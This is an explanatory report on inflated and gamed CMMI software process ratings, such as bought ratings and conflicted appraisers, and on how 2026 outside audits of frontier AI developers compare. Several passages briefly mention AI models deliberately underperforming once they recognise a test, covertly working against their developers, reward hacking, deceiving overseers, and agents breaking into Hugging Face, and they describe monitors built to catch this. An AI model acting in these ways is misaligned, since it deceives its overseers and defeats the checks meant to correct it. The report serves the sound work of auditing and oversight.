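# Inflated ratings and gamed assessments in software process certification, and what they mean for AI audits

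## What a software process rating is and how it is awarded

A software process rating grades how an organisation manages its software work, including how it estimates costs, controls changes, reviews code and learns from its errors. It does not cover the resulting software. The best-known ratings come from the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) and its successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which place an organisation on a scale from level 1 to level 5. Researchers in Pittsburgh devised the scale in the late 1980s to help the US military buy software. Commercial buyers took it up, and by the early 2000s an offshore software firm without a level 5 rating risked losing a great deal of American and European business. Some firms bought, staged or exaggerated their ratings. This history matters for AI audits because outside auditors have begun to examine the companies that build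 the most capable AI models, and they work under some of the same pressures.

### The Air Force's problem

In the 1980s the US Air Force and other parts of the Defense Department were handing more and more programming to contractors and had trouble telling the good ones from the bad. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004) recounts that Carnegie Mellon University won a bid to create the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which would improve the vetting. The institute did not please its customer at first. Watts Humphrey, a former head of software development at IBM, joined in 1986. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 19*, he recalled that the Air Force had sent the institute a list of ten demands, with help buying software at the top, and that the director had lost his post just as Humphrey arrived.

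Humphrey and a colleague visited MITRE, an engineering corporation that advised the Air Force, and heard about a study of 17 major software procurements. All 17 were late, by about 75% on average as Humphrey remembered it, so a four-year contract took seven years. When he asked how the 17 had been picked, he learned that they were all the large systems the division had. In that case, he replied, "you don't have a selection problem", because if every contractor was failing, no selection method would find a good one. He proposed finding out what competent software developers did differently and asking bidders about those practices. Hardly anyone had measured which practices helped, and Humphrey relied mostly on what he had seen at IBM, especially on the OS/360 operating system.

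The list became a questionnaire, which Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987) published as *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*. Its main premise was that the quality of a software product depends largely on the quality of the process used to make it. A trained team visited each bidder, normally for at least three working days, asked people from several projects yes-or-no questions and requested evidence for the most important answers. To reach level 2, a project needed a yes to at least 80% of the level 2 questions and at least 90% of the starred ones. For level 3, the same thresholds, which a footnote in the report describes as arbitrary, applied to the level 2 and 3 questions together, and so on for higher levels. The organisation's level was the average over its projects.

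People who were close to the model disagree about whether it began as a tool for choosing bidders. Koch says it did, and so does Bach (1994), a process specialist formerly at the software company Borland, in *The Immaturity of CMM*, an attack on the model. Curtis, one of the model's co-authors, denies this in *A Mature View of the CMM*, a reply to Bach, and traces the model to Humphrey's work inside IBM. Both accounts are partly right. Humphrey's team had assessed IBM's own laboratories, the first of which agreed only after the team promised to report the findings to nobody else. But the 1987 document is a procurement tool, with self-assessment as a second use. The difference matters because a laboratory that wants to improve gains by showing an assessor its worst project, while a bidder gains by hiding it.

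### The five levels

The 1987 report already contained the five levels, and they have changed little except in name.

| Level | Name in 1987 | Name in CMMI | A practice typical of the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Initial | None required; each project estimates and schedules in its own way |
| 2 | Repeatable | Managed | Projects estimate cost by a standard method and control changes to the requirements |
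| 3 | Defined | Defined | Projects hold design and code reviews under one organisation-wide process |
| 4 | Managed | Quantitatively Managed | Managers use data from reviews and tests to forecast how many errors to expect |
| 5 | Optimizing | Optimizing | Engineers trace errors to their causes and change the process to prevent them |

The levels come in this order because a firm that abandons its methods whenever a deadline looms has nothing stable to improve. Curtis compares this to golf, where an instructor cannot correct a beginner's swing until the beginner can repeat it. Level 2 therefore deals with commitments that staff can keep. Level 3 spreads the methods that worked best to all projects, and numbers from different projects are comparable only after this step. Levels 4 and 5, together known as high maturity, depend on comparable numbers because both require statistical management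 of important processes.

A maturity level is one grade for a whole organisational unit, while a capability level grades a single area of practice, such as planning or supplier management. A profile of capability levels can show that a firm plans very well but manages its suppliers badly. The maturity level, which is the rating buyers quote, cannot show this because it is a single number.

Firms like to call themselves "CMMI certified", but the steward, the body that owns the model and licenses its appraisers, has long insisted that it does not certify organisations, partly because a certificate implies repeated checks. Koch compared CMM with ISO 9000, a family of quality standards, and reported that American companies certified under ISO 9000 were reassessed every six months. The SEI did not want that role. "We weren't chartered to be policemen", one of its officials told him, describing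 it as a research and development group. The SEI also regarded a rating as true only of certain projects at a certain date. Humphrey went further in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 20*, saying that the levels were never meant to measure an organisation, only to motivate people to think about how they worked, and that refining them for precision was a mistake.

The distinction between a rating and a certification has become less clear. CMMI Institute, which now manages the model, still uses the word "certification" only for people, such as appraisers and instructors. But it also says that only it may affirm a rating, and it forbids companies to announce a rating before it has accepted the appraisal. A buyer could therefore reasonably mistake a rating for a certificate.

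### From questionnaire to CMMI

The questionnaire was used only briefly, partly because contractors learned to cram for it. In August 1991 Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1991) published the *Capability Maturity Model for Software*, which set out good practices in detail. The SEI also began to authorise lead appraisers, experienced practitioners who went into companies to verify that staff worked as management claimed. Similar models for other kinds of engineering followed. A joint project of government, industry and the SEI then merged several of these models into CMMI, and by 2004 the SEI planned to retire the original CMM at the end of 2005. By January 2013 CMMI had moved from the SEI to the new CMMI Institute. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and govern information technology, acquired the institute in 2016.

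CMMI version 2.0 appeared in March 2018 and version 3.0 in April 2023, according to CMMI Institute's *CMMI Model & Viewer Release Notes*. The newest version, 4.0, came out in 2026 as CMMI Artificial Intelligence Maturity (AIM). According to ISACA's *CMMI Institute Launches New AI Maturity AIM Model*, it adds guidance on AI to nearly half of the model's practices, and its pilot appraisals covered IBM Consulting, Infosys and a US government contractor. The oldest of these rating schemes now grades AI work, though its market is companies that build or use AI in general, not frontier developers specifically.

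### An appraisal, step by step

An appraisal is the formal examination that leads to a CMMI rating. It starts when the sponsor, either the organisation that wants the rating or its executive, orders the appraisal and agrees to pay for it. The basic sequence comes from the Software Engineering Institute's *Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), Version 1.1* (2001), under which the team examines evidence only after the objectives, scope, cost and schedule are in a plan. According to Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2025), an appraiser's blog, a company seeking its first rating must order a Benchmark Appraisal, the only type that can give a first rating. Organisations that already hold a rating can use a Sustainment Appraisal. An Evaluation Appraisal leaves no public result.

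The plan specifies the organisational unit, the part of the company that the appraisal covers. The unit may be one site or one division, and the rating applies only to that unit. Under the CMM, the team examined a supposedly representative subset of the unit's projects, usually 10% to 30%. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal Random Sample Generation Policy* now requires a computer system run by the steward to draw a random sample from information about the unit's projects and support functions for Benchmark and Sustainment Appraisals.

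A lead appraiser heads the team, which needs at least four people for a Benchmark Appraisal, and signs the rating. CMMI Institute's *New Update to CMMI Performance Solutions* lists the steps for newcomers seeking a lead appraiser's licence: serving on at least two appraisal teams, taking several courses and two examinations, applying, and finally being observed. Lead appraisers work under partner firms that hold a licence from the institute. The other team members need training but not a lead appraiser's licence. Under the CMM, these three to seven members were usually employees of the company being appraised.

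The team then gathers evidence. The 2001 method recognises four sources: documents, interviews, presentations and "instruments" (questionnaires and similar forms). A project plan or the minutes of a code review can provide a written record of a practice, and the team interviews managers and developers to check whether the record matches the work. Before the main examination, the team holds a readiness review to check whether the organisation has produced enough evidence to justify the visit. Koch estimated that the interviews for a CMM assessment take one to three weeks.

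The team must agree on how fully the organisation carries out each practice in scope. If it cannot agree, the appraisal ends with no level at all, according to another post on Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2025), which blames this mostly on the lead appraiser and only occasionally on a team member who will not compromise. The rule formally gives every member a veto, but it also gives everyone involved a reason to settle, since the sponsor must pay for the appraisal even if a deadlock leaves it without a rating. Once the team has agreed, it combines its judgements on single practices into verdicts on whole areas, which determine the level, and presents its findings to the sponsor.

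The lead appraiser sends the data to CMMI Institute. Before accepting the appraisal, the institute confirms that an authorised person led the team, that the members had the required training and that the data are complete. These checks cover procedure and do not re-examine the projects, although the institute reserves the right to audit any appraisal. According to CMMI Institute's *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026), an accepted result can go into a public register, the Published Appraisal Results System, if the organisation agrees. The entry disappears after three years, when the rating lapses. The guidance reports nearly 24,000 approved appraisals since 2019.

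### How level 5 became the price of entry

In 1994 hardly any organization held a high rating. Curtis recalled that executives at respected companies who had vowed "Level 5 by 1995!" were by then hoping for level 2 or 3. One of the few exceptions was a Motorola software operation in Bangalore, which had recently reached level 5.

Ten years later, many US government agencies wanted their bidders to have at least level 3. Corporate technology chiefs used the ratings to narrow down dozens of unfamiliar offshore firms, many of them Indian, and looked for level 5. Dennis Callahan, chief information officer of the insurer Guardian Life, told Koch that level 5 had once set a supplier apart but was now "a condition of getting into the game". He might still consider a start-up at level 3 or 4, but it would have to do much more to convince him.

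This happened first in offshore outsourcing because a buyer in New York could not easily visit twenty suppliers in India or ask around about their reputations, and a rating from 1 to 5 made them easy to compare. Indian firms had the strongest reason to get the rating, and by 2004 India had reported more level 5 assessments than any other country. But earning a high rating honestly took a long time. Koch put the average climb from level 1 to level 5 at seven years and the price of the assessment alone at about $100,000, a small part of the cost of building the processes. Some Indian firms were meanwhile hiring 50 or 60 developers a week, and a young company that waited seven years would have missed the boom.

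Both sides of the 1994 dispute had seen the danger of aiming for a level. Bach used the term "level envy" for firms that pursue the next level and forget the improvement it was supposed to represent. Curtis, who defended the model, largely agreed. He wrote that when a firm's programme aims at a level, everyone involved in the follow-up assessment has an interest in the higher grade and none in finding real problems, so people give canned answers. He added that the SEI trained the people who evaluated bidders to ignore the level and compare each firm's strengths and weaknesses. This was sensible advice, but outsourcing customers still judged firms by their level.

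### Inflation and gaming

Two kinds of failure followed, certification inflation and assessment gaming. Certification inflation means awarding organisations higher ratings than their practice supports. (The steward avoids the word "certification", but most buyers use it, and this report does too.) Assessment gaming means arranging what an assessor sees so that the result is better than ordinary practice deserves. Gaming is one cause of inflation, but a compliant appraiser can inflate a rating without any staging, and a nervous company may coach its staff for an appraisal it would have passed anyway. The remedies also differ, since surprise interviews may catch a coached workforce but will do nothing about an appraiser who has already promised the level.

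A rating can fail wherever someone makes a choice or withholds a fact: who picks and pays the appraiser, what the appraiser sees, how a team turns hundreds of judgements into one digit, what the public learns, how long the rating lasts, and who checks the appraisers and punishes false ratings. Even if nothing goes wrong at these points, a level 5 rating is worth having only if it predicts something about the quality of the work.

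## How frontier AI developers are audited in 2026

In an audit of a frontier AI developer, a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of ability, the developer agrees to give an outside group access to certain models, records and staff. The group then reports on the questions that the agreement covers, rather than giving a grade from 1 to 5. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observed that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. This has since changed a little. In the autumn, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and the developers and evaluators published many of the conditions.

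### Models, safeguards and company practices

Auditors test a model's behaviour by giving it tasks and recording what it does. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, outside groups tested whether it could plan laboratory work, attack computer systems, carry out long tasks alone or deceive the people overseeing it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), these groups received early versions of the model. Several could also read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This text can reveal that a model has recognised a test and is doing badly on purpose.

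An audit of safeguards covers the measures around the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers and monitors that scan AI agents' work for signs of trouble. The groups that tested GPT-5 on biology and hacking tried it with and without its safeguards, and the difference in results gives some idea of what the safeguards achieve.

Company practices are the closest equivalent in AI auditing to what a CMMI appraisal examines. They include how staff decide that a model is safe enough to use, whether monitors cover everywhere the company runs it, and how people respond when a monitor raises an alarm. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), an essay from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues that many risks depend as much on such procedures as on the model. It adds that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version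 of a model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage would have been too late for the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried a broader approach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined whether the AI agents these companies use internally might pursue aims their developers did not intend. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

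A developer can also write its own argument that a risk is low and ask an outsider to check it. Anthropic does this with its Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on the danger of a model automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

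The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report and reached a different conclusion. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A pass-or-fail verdict would have left out the most useful part of both reviews.

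### METR at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likens the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic says it is giving this access because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see this information and publish their reasoned conclusions about it. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine.

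EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace and may use internal tools. METR publishes its own results, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic has no veto over them. Anthropic may still require METR to remove certain sensitive information, but METR may then tell readers about the removal and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and a more limited right to publish.

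The first large product of the arrangement, METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, appeared on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, starting two months before the public announcement. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

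METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Readers cannot follow most of the reasoning behind this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but the table was hard to write because describing some of the removed items clearly would have revealed the confidential information.

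A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic why it had made the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The company declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off Anthropic was still weighing.

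### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's older contracts gave it more control. According to excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, the contracts required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. They also treated an unreleased model's outputs, and any work based on them, as confidential. OpenAI said it used its right of approval to check confidentiality and factual accuracy.

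After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Later that month OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it.

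On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a developer, in principle close to an employee's. Each of the four has a limited task in this first phase. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

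| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that its tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that one run |
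| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating) | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

METR can choose its own priorities within the selected run. It has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors, which it has stress-tested once before. Goodfire's work is less like an audit, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety.

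The engagements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and may screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can appeal disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

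All four may publish, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove even evidence that supports a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee may learn of problems in these models that the public report cannot mention.

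Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees may speak with the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

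These terms fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. But on December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

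### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on what the auditors saw and what they had to take on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues, a group of more than forty that includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to measure how much confidence an audit gives. The levels do not measure how safe the company is, so even an audit at the highest level, AAL-4, could find appalling practices.

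| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can establish | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information that the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Risks at the level of the company as well as the system | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
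| AAL-3 | Few assumptions | Risks across all relevant systems and organisational processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Not even the company's good faith | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

AAL-3 and AAL-4 need technical and organisational advances, and the proposal calls for research and early trials to make them possible. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and extensive internal data, but focused on a single question about the pace of research. Under the proposal, auditors would collectively cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. OpenAI's first four assessments deal almost entirely with unintended behaviour.

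The proposal also sets no fixed period for which an audit is valid. Because a developer may change its model within days, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when one of those assumptions no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep examinations of slow-changing matters, such as governance, with new reviews after a major release or serious incident and automated monitoring in between.

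### Certificates and maturity ratings for AI management

A developer that wants a more conventional credential can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. The standard requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An outside certification body reviews the documents, then visits to check that the organisation follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

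Anthropic announced such a certificate in January 2025. It means that an accredited body found a working management system within a stated scope. This doesn't establish that a model is safe, because the standard sets out how an organisation should manage risk but lets it decide how much risk to accept. A company could meet the standard and still release a model that an outside evaluator would have held back.

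CMMI AIM, the newest version of CMMI, rates how well an organisation adopts and governs AI, rather than leading to a certificate as ISO/IEC 42001 does. A bank might find the rating useful when choosing a contractor for an AI project. But an appraisal is not a safety audit of frontier models, and it would not reveal whether a new AI system can hide its intentions from its developer or help someone make a biological weapon.

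### What the law requires

The audits at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, but both companies have publicly pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic made the pledge by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of keeping the same pledge.

The European Union comes closest to requiring audits by law. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. The Commission may also evaluate a model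 itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

The Act does not require a developer to hire an outside auditor, but a company that signs the safety and security chapter of the Act's code of practice commits to having qualified independent evaluators test its model. The code allows exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Signing is optional, since a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

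California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also report how far outside evaluators took part, though it could lawfully report that none did. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both this law and the European code. The document covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and the loss of human control over AI.

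New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Starting January 1, 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but they will not have to undergo an outside audit.

Congress has passed no law requiring audits of frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come close. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set out five principles for federal or other safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves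 itself. White mentioned these principles to the British committee in the letter refusing it the full METR report.

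## Who chooses and pays the appraiser

A company that wants a CMMI rating picks its own lead appraiser and pays for the appraisal. It may already have paid consultants, sometimes from the appraiser's own firm, to help it prepare. If a contract requires a certain level, the appraiser the company hires decides whether it can bid.

### Ratings for sale

Around 1994, two lead appraisers met with an executive whose company needed a level 2 rating to bid on Defense Department contracts. One of the appraisers, whom Koch calls Jane Smith, knew from early discussions that the company was at level 1. The executive asked, "How much for a Level 2?" Smith left the room, but the other appraiser stayed and the company got its level 2 rating.

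Jane Smith is a pseudonym. Koch published her account ten years later without identifying the company or the second appraiser, so outsiders cannot check it. If it is accurate, her refusal did not stop the rating, because the executive needed only one of the two appraisers to agree.

Koch also quoted, by name, Frank Koch, a lead appraiser at the consultancy Process Strategies who shares the reporter's surname. Frank Koch said that some Chinese consulting firms had promised their clients a certain level and then expected him to award it, though he thought levels 2 and 3 were unreasonable for some of these clients. He called the practice "selling a rating" and said his firm refused to work with certain consultancies because of it. He did not name the consultancies or their clients.

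In this version, the client has already paid for a level when the appraiser arrives. An appraiser who finds a lower level disappoints both the client and the consultancy that brought in the work. One who depends on such referrals could inflate ratings for years without taking a bribe.

Two accounts cannot show how common the practice was. Other appraisers told Koch that colleagues were still cheating, but the SEI would acknowledge only one recent case of revoking a licence over an improper rating.

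### Where the demand comes from

Contract conditions explain much of the pressure. In *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (2007), Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, most of them US defence officials, reported that many Defense Department programmes were asking for maturity levels in their calls for bids. The department itself had no policy requiring any level and preferred to promote CMMI as a tool for internal improvement.

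Public authorities can also encourage ratings more directly. The Chinese city of Shenyang, for example, had policies to support the use of CMM by 2005. Where such support includes money for reaching a level, it makes the level more valuable, as a contract does, but the firm can collect the money without having to persuade a customer.

The market is now much larger than in Koch's day. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) counts 5,120 appraisals in 2025, up from 4,548 the year before. China accounts for 79.4% of the appraised organisational units, the United States for 9.5% and India for 6.8%. No other country reaches 1%. By late 2004, Chinese firms had gone through fewer than 200 appraisals in all.

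The concentration in China shows where firms want ratings, but it is not evidence of fraud. Frank Koch's complaint concerned some consultancies more than twenty years ago. To find out whether ratings are more inflated in one country than another, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of appraised units in each.

Appraisals fell in the United States in 2025, and CMMI Institute attributes this mainly to disruption in federal contracting, caused by the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency and a government shutdown. This suggests that firms buy appraisals at least partly to win government contracts, since a pause in government purchasing should have mattered less if they wanted ratings chiefly to improve their own work.

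Level 3 made up 75% of the 2025 appraisals and level 5 another 24%, which leaves 1% for levels 1, 2 and 4 together. Many US agencies required at least level 3 in 2004, and buyers of offshore services looked for level 5. Firms choose which level to aim at, so honest appraisals could produce this clustering. But a firm that was simply improving step by step would sometimes stop at level 4 for a while and get rated there, and almost none do.

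About 72% of appraisals covered units with no more than 50 full-time employees, and a single contract can determine whether a business of that size has a good year. The institute licenses more than 300 partner firms, so a sponsor who dislikes one firm's attitude can hire another.

### Coaching and appraising

A company at level 1 that needs level 3 usually has to write new procedures, train its staff and rehearse for the appraisal. Consultancies sell help with this, and some also supply the lead appraiser. The appraiser may then judge work that a colleague designed or that the appraiser recommended.

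The SEI's one clear rule about this was "Do not appraise your own work", which meant that anyone who had written a process could not appraise it (Hayes, 2007). *Appraisal Program Quality Report*, the presentation by the SEI's own quality staff that gave this rule, also listed questions the SEI had yet to answer: how much coaching by an appraiser was too much, how much training was too much, whether an appraiser could stay objective after a series of informal appraisals leading up to the formal one, and whether a consultant could sit on the team that appraised a client.

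The question about informal appraisals is probably the hardest. A company has good reason to order one as a rehearsal, since a failed appraisal is expensive and an appraiser who already knows the company will work faster. But an appraiser who has run three rehearsals, each ending with a list of things to fix, is partly judging whether their own advice worked. A low rating would embarrass the appraiser as well as the client. Hayes promised a stronger policy but didn't say where it would set the limit.

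Until 2007 a company could employ its own lead appraiser and rate itself, as Koch had found in 2004. The reforms that Schaeffer and colleagues describe barred lead appraisers from awarding levels to their own employers, but the rest of the appraisal team could still be employees of the company. A lead appraiser who spoke to Koch anonymously described the strain on such employees, who are supposed to be objective while their employer wants a particular level.

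An outside appraiser doesn't report to anyone in the company but may still want its next contract, especially if that contract includes consulting. The best-known example comes from accounting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A client that also pays for consulting can withdraw that money too, and it can be more than the audit fee.

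The CMMI Institute now forbids the sale that Frank Koch described. The violations listed in its *CMMI Quality* (2025), a policy first issued in 2016, include guaranteeing a level to a sponsor, granting an inflated level and knowingly accepting falsified evidence. Partner firms may not put terms in their client contracts that would lead to a violation, and penalties range from a warning to the loss of a licence. A written guarantee should therefore be rare, but a consultancy can imply much the same thing by mentioning that none of its clients has ever failed.

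The steward also has a financial interest, because it charges usage fees for appraisals. It keeps the fee even if it rejects the result, so rejecting one doesn't directly cost it money. But a reputation for strictness might lead firms to order fewer appraisals.

### When inflating a rating pays

The incentive can be written as an inequality. Inflating a rating pays when

G > p × L

where G is the extra profit from the higher rating, p is the probability that someone detects and punishes the inflation, and L is the loss if that happens. The right-hand side is the expected loss. A cheat who is rarely caught may ignore even a very large penalty.

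The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose an appraiser expects $60,000 of profit from future work if the client gets the level it wants, but would lose the licence and $600,000 of future earnings if caught inflating the rating. The expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of detection is 10%. If the chance is only 2%, the expected loss is $12,000 and the appraiser profits by inflating the rating. At 20%, the expected loss is $120,000 and the appraiser does better by being honest.

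Suppose the rating would bring the sponsor a contract worth $2 million in profit, and exposure would cost it $5 million. At the same 20% chance of detection, its expected loss is $1 million, which leaves it $1 million ahead. The appraiser would expect to lose only $60,000 by cheating, so the sponsor could make up the difference with a generous consulting contract and both would gain. Together they would gain $2.06 million from cheating and lose $5.6 million if exposed, so the chance of detection would have to exceed about 37% to make cheating unprofitable for the pair.

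A penalty that would deter an appraiser acting alone may therefore fail once the sponsor can share the gains with the appraiser. The calculation also shows that a threshold is dangerous because it can make G large. When buyers exclude every bidder below level 3, the whole contract can depend on one disputed judgement. G would usually be small if buyers instead gave a little more credit for each improvement.

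The inequality leaves out conscience, which presumably explains why Smith walked out. It also leaves out self-deception. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial, even if they want to. Such an auditor never weighs p against L, so heavier penalties would have little effect.

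### Shopping for a favourable opinion

Ratings can rise even when every appraiser is honest, if the customer chooses among them. Suppose, again for illustration, that an honest appraiser has a 20% chance of mistakenly rating a level 2 company at level 3. If the company can get three independent opinions and use the best, its chance of reaching level 3 rises to about 49%, because all three appraisers would have to be right to prevent it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). A CMMI sponsor can do this to some extent by sounding out several appraisers, or ordering an unpublished Evaluation Appraisal, before deciding whom to hire for the appraisal that counts.

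Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, face a similar problem because the borrower often pays for the grade. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies from 2011. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these obligations more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

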